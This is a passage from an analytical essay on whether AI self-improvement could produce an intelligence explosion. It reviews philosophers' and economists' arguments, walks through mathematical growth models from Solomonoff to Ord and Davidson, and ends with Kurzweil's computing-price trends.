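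Thorstad says that his arguments don't show the singularity is physically impossible. They put the burden of proof on its supporters, and he is right that Chalmers and Bostrom don't meet it. But he also writes that the hypothesis is so weak that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". That goes beyond his arguments, because the strongest of them depend on rates that could turn out to favor either side.

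### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises far beyond the human level. Chalmers agrees that either could happen without the other, though he thinks they would work especially well together.

Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world to show how the same speedup would look different from inside and outside. If extra compute sped up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor, the insiders wouldn't notice any change in their own world. If they could look out, they would see us slowing down. We would see them speeding up until we could no longer follow. For a while we could record them and replay the recording in slow motion, but we would fall further and further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed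 information looks exactly like random noise, so an advanced society that stored its information efficiently might eventually look to us like a physical process without thought.

The result is different if the extra compute goes to only part of this world:

- If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation but receive less information in that time. Their decisions become better reasoned and less well informed. Kurzweil's scientists are in this position when they wait for an experiment to finish.
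- If the compute goes towards more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the size of a group and the quality of its decisions.

The effect of an intelligence explosion on outsiders also depends on where the compute comes from. In an inward explosion, the machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and we could watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers and eventually compete with us for it.

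Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both the minds inside it and the people outside. Chalmers is more optimistic that it could be observed. He argues that a real speed-up would be uneven, so insiders could compare themselves with something that hadn't accelerated. Better algorithms would also change what insiders could do, as well as how fast they did it. He thinks outsiders would probably notice effects on their own surroundings.

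Chalmers also doubts that the distinction between speed and intelligence would matter much in practice. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be many levels beyond us, whether we called it fast or intelligent. For the question of runaway technology, the useful measure is what such minds produce in a calendar year.

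Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with a fixed amount of compute, even if algorithms improve. His claim would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but he offers little argument for it. Whether he is right depends on how long better algorithms can keep substituting for more computers, which has to be measured.

### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI self-improvement on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Yudkowsky thought that a single system could do this largely by itself and end up far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that progress would stay spread across many teams that use and improve one another's tools.

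Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep them secret, improve them in a rapid cycle and then "take over the world" by undercutting most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped to make better tools, but by his count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

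Hanson then gave the example of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone, and he spent years on this kind of self-improvement. Yet his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would not need such a community too.

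Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He emphasised recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes its own structure. A mouse makes an engineer's work a little easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity, together with the way early gains help to win later ones, explained why human brains took over the world but Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

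Engelbart's failure shows that a self-improving loop can be real and still too weak to matter, so the fact that AI helps build AI isn't enough to show that an intelligence explosion will follow. But his tools never did the inventing themselves, so his case is a poor guide to machines that can. The disagreement is about how much of each improvement a system can find on its own, and how quickly its discoveries leak to competitors. Hanson argued that leaks and shared standards had kept farming and industry from giving one group a permanent lead.

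Even if Hanson is right, there could still be an explosion. Hutter cites his suggestion that machine intelligence might make the economy double every month, or even every week. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) also expect an explosion, but they doubt that a lone inventor could start one in secret. They think it would begin when an AI that understood its own design was put to work in an AI laboratory. The debate therefore matters much more for who would control the technology than for whether it would accelerate.

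### Intelligence that depends on civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet holds that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a clever child raised in the jungle would grow up as "but a hairless ape". He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

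Good's argument has a weakness that the parody of the superteacher does not address. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person builds an AI system from nothing. Designers rely on books, computers, mathematics and the work of many other people. A machine could therefore surpass every individual and still be a worse designer than the civilisation that produced it. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

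But machines would have access to much of the same civilisation. Chalmers replies to similar objections that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can give them to an AI or simulate them. Developers could also run many copies of an AI researcher, so comparing AI with one person would soon stop being relevant.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, without studying any human games, it went far beyond the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. This shows that a machine doesn't always need the culture that people need. However, Go is an easy case because the program could simulate the game perfectly and always determine who had won. Experiments in AI research rarely give such quick and certain results.

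Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. If a coin has come up heads a thousand times, a method that expects another head will do better in our world than one that doesn't. We can't infer from the theorem how far a machine could surpass us in the real world.

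A more substantial disagreement is about what holds research back. Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be 50 times faster, which would fit half a century of progress at the present rate into a year. Their answers are very far apart, and neither of them measured anything.

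Finally, Chollet argues that civilisation has long been improving itself, and that its progress has been roughly linear because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel out the feedback. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy, though he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames bureaucracy for it. He also argues that some feedback loops, such as the one in a nuclear bomb, are much faster and more dangerous than others, such as an investment that earns interest. Chollet's essay doesn't establish that an explosion is impossible, because past human progress gives only indirect evidence of how much the bottlenecks would ease with better machines.

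### Many minds instead of one

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept the idea of an explosion but reject the picture of a single giant mind. They argue that intelligence has always been social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people pass on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing and law let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

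Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the researchers had earlier found that these chains often resemble a conversation in which speakers with different points of view question and correct each other. When the researchers encouraged such conversations, the models did better on hard problems. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and to grow like a city.

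The finding about reasoning models can support the opposite conclusion equally well. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a single system may contain the society that intelligence supposedly requires. Yudkowsky says in his reply to Chollet that it matters little whether we describe a computing system as one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves coherently from the outside. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. One strong mind can sometimes outperform a crowd because people share their thoughts slowly and lose much of them along the way. AI agents might share theirs far more efficiently, but this needs testing.

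Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" more broadly than Good did, to include the rise of language and writing, which took many generations. They say that in a very real sense the next explosion "is already here". That definition leaves little to dispute, but it doesn't tell us whether AI will compress years of progress into months. Their argument gives reason to doubt that one machine would do everything alone, but it leaves open how fast a society of machines could improve itself and whether people would slow it down by remaining part of it.

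### The "self" in self-improvement

If intelligence is spread across many models, people and tools, it is unclear what is supposed to be improving itself. Salvaggio (2026) puts this question to the AI companies in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The "self" could be a trained model, a group of copies that divide up a task, or a whole company with its staff, data and computers. A company that uses AI to build better AI is improving itself, but that doesn't mean the AI could keep improving without the company.

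Salvaggio's main objection is to a closed loop, in which copies of one model learn only from each other. He expects the copies to behave like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the system amplifies its own output until all you hear is a howl, because they have had the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. To keep improving, the loop needs varied input and an outside signal that separates good results from bad ones.

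For tasks such as coding and mathematics, a computer can often supply that signal by checking the answer, and developers have used such checks to make models much better at them. Salvaggio argues that research also involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognising when an approach has failed. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents handled the engineering but did badly at these other parts.

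The comparison with a microphone applies to an AI that has contact only with its own output, but neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's requires such isolation. An AI doing research that trains a new model and tests it on fresh data gets information it didn't produce itself. Much of AI research yields results of this kind, such as how accurately a model predicts text for a given amount of compute. Salvaggio himself says that building in more variety is "not an impossible task".

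His doubt about research judgement is harder to answer. It is an example of Chalmers's worry that abilities that amplify themselves may not improve other abilities. If practice on checkable tasks also makes models better at choosing what to study, the loop can run with less and less human help. Otherwise, people will have to keep supplying that judgement, and the speed at which they work will limit the loop.

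## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Chalmers's and Thorstad's arguments both depend on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and how much faster the improved machines can look for it. Mathematical models can show what would follow from any assumed rates, but they can't determine the rates themselves.

### Solomonoff's series

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if AI systems took over making computers faster. He arrived at the series that Yudkowsky later used, in which successive doublings of speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

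Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chipmakers have needed more and more labour and money to keep improving their chips, and that there is a limit to how quickly they can release a new generation.

### Moravec's refinement

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much weaker the feedback could be and still cause runaway growth. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. For example, one discovery might halve the number of calculations a task needs, and another might double the number of circuits that fit on a chip. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades under Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed goes to infinity at a finite date.

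Moravec thought his first assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. If computing speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. He was surprised to find that if total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, knowledge still becomes infinite in a finite time.

The same threshold appears in Solomonoff's series. Suppose each generation of computers takes the same amount of thought to design, and the first takes two years. If the designers' speed rises with the square of the generation number, the design times in years are 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 3.3 years. If the speed rises in proportion to the generation number, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Their total has no upper limit, and the speed grows only exponentially over time.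 A hundred generations take about 10 years, and a million take about 29.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) simplifies the model to a single quantity that grows at a rate equal to some power of itself. The quantity goes to infinity at time 1 if the power is 2, at time 10 if it is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01. Any power above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, but with a power close to 1, the growth is hard to tell from exponential growth using rough measurements. By time 10, the quantity with a power of 1.01 has grown about 38,000-fold, while an exponential that started at the same rate has grown 22,000-fold.

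### The research growth equation

Most recent models of self-improving AI adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The other two numbers describe the obstacles to progress:

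- λ is the gain from more simultaneous research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The square-root rule is the case in which λ is 0.5.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size achieves only half its original percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of technology falls as its level, A, rises. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

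After full automation, better technology supplies more researchers directly. The growth exponent p follows in three steps:

1. The amount of AI labour is compute (C) multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Putting CA in place of L gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
3. If compute stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, which we can call k. Adding the two powers of A gives dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

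Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, though A keeps growing. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with every improvement, and A goes to infinity at a finite date.

Researchers also describe the balance between the two obstacles by the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Both p and r are above 1 when λ is larger than β and below 1 when it is smaller, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but they are different numbers. (Confusingly, Ord and some others use r for the growth exponent.) The table shows invented cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes two years.

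| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15% longer | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same | never |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 30 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 15 years |
| 1 | 0 | no finite value | 2 | 50% shorter | 4 years |

The last row is Solomonoff's series, in which ideas never get harder to find and extra labour is never wasted. The two rows above it have the same r, but their dates are about 15 years apart.

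Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately, because in steady growth with human researchers, A grows r times as fast as research effort. If effort grows by about 10% a year and efficiency by about 15%, r is about 1.5. Researchers using the conventional model treat such a figure as a forecast of what will happen after automation, but Trammell disputes this inference in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

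Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the equation assumes that more researchers can make up for less ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation would therefore overestimate progress if the first automated researchers are mediocre.

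### Growth between exponential and singular

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from raising A to a fixed power, which economists do largely for convenience. Other formulas give growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date.

His main example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate equals the logarithm of A. This growth rate doubles when A rises from a thousand to a million, and doubles again when A reaches a trillion. With p = 2, the growth rate would double every time A doubled. The A log A formula produces the double-exponential growth that Kurzweil describes, which stays finite at every date.

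The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times taken by each small increase from the starting point upwards. Each of these times is the size of the increase divided by the speed of growth at that level. If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity in that time. The sum has no limit for A log A, but it is finite if the logarithm is squared. Moravec had found the same thing in 2003 with a slightly different formula.

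Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord quotes, he doubted that a finite world could produce unlimited knowledge or computing power. He also thought double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data.

The formula could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, perhaps by learning from the others. The total would contribute the A, and the slight gain from learning would contribute the logarithm. But Ord admits that this requires precise conditions. If researchers duplicated even a little of one another's work, or ideas became even slightly harder to find, growth would probably not follow the formula. His stronger reason for expecting growth to stay finite is that real improvements take time.

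### Loops that move in steps

The equations so far describe smooth growth, in which every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. A real AI system has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If A grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If the improvement arrives only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period. The same is true for any formula and any fixed time between improvements.

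An infinity therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. They have to shrink towards zero, and they have to do so fast enough.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total. They can get smaller, but not too quickly.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop whose generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and whose capability is multiplied by 2^A on every turn. Capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite in finite time, because the generation times add up to infinity. In a second loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01, so the times shrink very slightly faster, and it adds only 1/n to capability. This loop reaches infinite capability in finite time because its generation times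 have a finite sum, while the small gains still add up to infinity.

The second loop is hardly an explosion, though. If the first turn takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 100 years and seven months. One year before that, the loop has completed about 10^200 turns, but A, which reached 1 on the first turn, is only about 461. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how much it would change the world in any particular decade.

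Generation time (how long a system takes to build its successor) is easily confused with doubling time (how long capability takes to double). If each generation takes a month and multiplies capability by a factor that grows without limit, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Growth is then faster than exponential, but there is no mathematical singularity because capability does not become infinite in a finite time.

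### Solomonoff's series with a floor

Ord expects every kind of self-improvement loop to have a minimum time per cycle. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while developing better training methods takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord expects these improvements to run out soon if the model itself doesn't change.

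The table shows how a floor changes Solomonoff's series if no doubling can take less than a week. It rounds two years to 104 weeks.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished without a floor (week) | Finished with a one-week floor (week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 4 | 156 | 156 |
| 4 | 16 | 195 | 195 |
| 7 | 128 | 206.4 | 206.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 207.8 | 209.4 |
| 20 | about a million | two minutes before week 208 ends | 219.4 |
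| 60 | about a billion billion | a tiny fraction of a second before week 208 ends | 259.4 |

The two versions are identical for the first seven doublings. After that, computer speed in the version with a floor grows exponentially, doubling every week. Its computers are a billion billion times faster than at the start before the end of the fifth year.

How long each turn must take matters much more than whether there is a minimum at all. With a minimum of one week, growth would settle at a doubling every week, 104 times as fast as the original pace of a doubling every two years. But if each turn had to include a training run and subsequent testing, the minimum might be six months. Growth would then settle at two doublings a year, only four times the original pace. Either minimum would keep growth from becoming infinite, but only the one-week minimum would lead to a world that Kurzweil would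 recognise as a singularity.

### Multiplying the links in a loop

The standard equation treats self-improvement as a single step from better algorithms to more labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide this step into links and measure the strength of each by its elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, the elasticity of that link is 0.5.

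Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the direct loop, existing algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to discover. In the longer loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes discoveries faster. To find the strength of a loop, you multiply the elasticities of its links. To find the total feedback, you add up the loops. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

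a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery, b is the effect of efficiency on capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery. For example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 1.6, the longer loop has a strength of 0.8 and the total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of compute for experiments cuts c in half, the total falls to 0.8 and progress slows.

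The standard equation is a special case of this one, in which the direct effect is 1 − β, the longer loop has a strength of λ, and their total is the growth exponent p. The more general version allows the strength of each link to vary, and researchers could measure each link separately. In a first, very rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each step in capability now raises research productivity by 9%, below the model's threshold of 15%.

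*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar balance as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Below 1, the effect of each improvement fades over successive cycles. The threshold depends on how the whole research process works, so it needn't coincide with any particular level of AI ability. When several organisations share their improvements, the model shows that the research community can pass the threshold even if no single organisation does. This fits Hanson's picture of progress spread across many teams better than Yudkowsky's of one system getting far ahead.

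### Adding hardware and the economy

The models described so far assume a fixed amount of compute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others. For instance, AI might design better chips, which could run more AI researchers working on software. They also add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research and more computers.

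Links between sectors can produce an acceleration that no sector could sustain alone. Suppose software research and chip research each have an internal feedback strength of 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the threshold. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either field speeds up research in the other by 0.3%. Two such sectors accelerate if the product of their cross-links is greater than the product of their shortfalls. Here the cross-links multiply to 0.09 and the shortfalls to 0.04, so both fields accelerate. If each cross-link were only 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and both fields would slow down.

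In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, the same economists estimate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive (super-exponential) economic growth. Automating 8% would double the growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of goods and services, because the returns to research have fallen much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

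The 13% figure depends heavily on how the model combines human and automated tasks. In the formula that Davidson and colleagues use, more of one kind of work can always compensate for a shortage of another. If AI increases the work done on 13% of an activity's tasks a thousandfold, the activity's total output rises about 2.5 times, and further increases keep raising it. If the tasks instead follow one another like stages in a project, making 13% of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole project by only 15%, and the project can't go any faster until AI takes over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the low threshold no longer applies. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

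Hardware loops are therefore stronger than the software loop, though slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The paper argues for these figures but does not calculate them from a model, so they are best treated as informed opinion.

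### One unimproved component

AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a system takes 100 units of compute, split evenly between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 units, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5. Even if the second process needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient.

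Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. At first, a 1% improvement in the second process makes training about 0.5% more efficient. After the hundredfold improvement, another 1% makes training only 0.01% more efficient. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so if one link weakens towards zero, the whole loop does too. Progress can therefore accelerate for a while, with total feedback above 1, and then stall.

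The size of the spurt depends on how much of the work AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. At that pace, the doubling in the example equals less than eight months of ordinary progress. But if the unimproved process used only 1% of the compute, the spurt could make training nearly a hundred times as efficient, equal to about four years of progress. A temporary spurt could therefore still count as an intelligence explosion if it happened within a few months.

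A component may also have little room for improvement. If the programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations already use 50% of its capacity, perfecting them can only double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check with little computation, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect less help with designing a new kind of model, because testing the design requires an expensive training run.

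Fixed compute might produce a similar stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a laboratory whose algorithms are already suited to computers ten times larger than its own gains nothing by improving them further. Some evidence suggests that recent advances in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, but that may be because researchers were looking for ways to use growing computers. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on a small scale.

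### Ceilings and phases

Even if every component improves, growth has to stop somewhere. Ord describes several possible ceilings at very different heights:

- **Physics.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Matter and energy are limited too. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and collecting resources from the others would be slow.
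- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, may make much poorer use of its compute than some other design would.
- **Data.** A very intelligent system might still lack skills because nobody has recorded the information needed to train them, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

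The process might also stall below all of these because of a flaw in the AI that started it, so two intelligence explosions could stop at different levels. Writers who assume that an explosion would end in perfect rationality are therefore leaving out part of the argument.

Early growth may not reveal a limit. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls as A approaches its limit. If the limit is a million times the starting level, it initially reduces that rate by one part in a million, which is too little to detect. By the time A is halfway to the limit, the rate has fallen by half.

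Putting a floor on generation time together with a ceiling on capability, Ord suggests that an explosion might have four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
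4. Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth levels off.

With the one-week floor, Solomonoff's series completes the second phase in just under four years. If the ceiling were a billion times the starting speed, the third phase would last about five months before growth began to level off. In hindsight, this might look like one sudden jump between two long, calm periods, although growth was never singular.

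Ord's phases depend on each turn improving capability by roughly the same percentage. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, growth in the third phase would be linear. The order of the phases could also change, because capability might reach its ceiling while the generation time was still falling.

### The scale of intelligence

Efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of compute a task requires, but intelligence doesn't, so its growth can look completely different on two reasonable scales. If a system scores 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in successive years, its growth is exponential. On a scale that takes the logarithm of those scores, the same system gets 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its growth is linear. Elo ratings in chess have the same problem. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or showing diminishing returns, mean little without a reason to prefer one scale.

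Whether growth counts as singular depends less on the choice of scale. If a score goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that growth that is singular on one scale is also singular on another, as long as neither scale can rise without limit while the other stays finite.

Some popular measures fail this test, such as the average number of steps a system completes between mistakes. A system that gets 90% of steps right makes one mistake in ten steps on average, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one in a thousand. If accuracy reaches 100%, the average becomes infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes. Ord compares this to an infinity in the early mathematics of black holes, at the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists eventually realised that that infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

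He thinks the time horizon has the same weakness. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled human needs. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

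The elasticity approach avoids part of the problem. Suppose we replace a capability score with its square. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises the score by about twice the percentage it did before, but each 1% increase in the score contributes half as much to research. These changes cancel when we multiply the elasticities, so the strength of the loop stays the same. Researchers can therefore study whether progress in algorithms leads to further progress without agreeing on what intelligence is. They would still need a meaningful scale to say how much more intelligent the resulting systems were.

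### Forecasting from a growth curve

A model can show that a set of assumptions leads to a runaway, and it can identify which number would have to be different to prevent one. It is much less reliable for judging from a few years of data whether a runaway has begun. Suppose AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the standard equation, rising growth rates like these would mean that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite. The outcome depends on how capability grows at levels that nobody has reached, and only the assumed formula connects those levels to the data.

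For the same reason, Ord treats an estimate of p above or below 1 as limited evidence for or against singular growth. The measurements are also noisy, and small differences in p near 1 change the outcome. A laboratory that estimated p at 1.0, give or take 0.1, couldn't tell whether its progress would slow, stay exponential or run away.

Ord recommends paying more attention to how p is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it practises on tasks with checkable answers. A fall in generation time from six months to six weeks would be a warning even if growth could never be singular. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still have to absorb a decade of progress every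 year.

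## What long historical trends show

Nobody can measure how fast a machine would improve itself at a level no machine has reached, so both sides of the dispute also look to the past. If growth in technology, population and economic output has been speeding up for thousands of years, runaway change might be a continuation of that trend. Kurzweil argues this about technology, and economists have tested similar ideas on population and output.

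### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns. People use the best tools of one stage to build the tools of the next, so progress gets faster. Success also attracts money and effort, which speeds it up further. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that flattens as the method nears its limits. Engineers then switch to a new method, and in Kurzweil's view the curves join into one long exponential.

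Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes. Exponential growth would make a straight line on the chart's scale, but the line curves upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

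Kurzweil explains the bend with a small model in which computers produce new knowledge about computers. Computing power rises only in proportion to that knowledge, so growth is exponential, a case Moravec also considered. Kurzweil then adds exponential growth in spending on computers, which produces a double exponential. The bend therefore comes from rising spending, which can't outgrow the economy for ever. People did nearly all the designing in the twentieth century, so a good fit to that century's machines doesn't test a loop in which machines design their successors.

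### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gets his dates by extending the trend in computing power per dollar. He estimates that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

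Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on his forecasts, traces the second date to his 2005 prediction that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars would then buy 10^35, roughly a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. He therefore based 2045 on the price of computing, without estimating how quickly AI could improve itself. He keeps that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and the book's cover repeats 2029.

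### How the computing trend has held

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is a doubling about every 16 months. The formula he fitted in 2001 implies a rise of about 220,000 times over the same period, about 20 times the increase he reports. By his own figures, growth stayed exponential, but the growth rate stopped rising.

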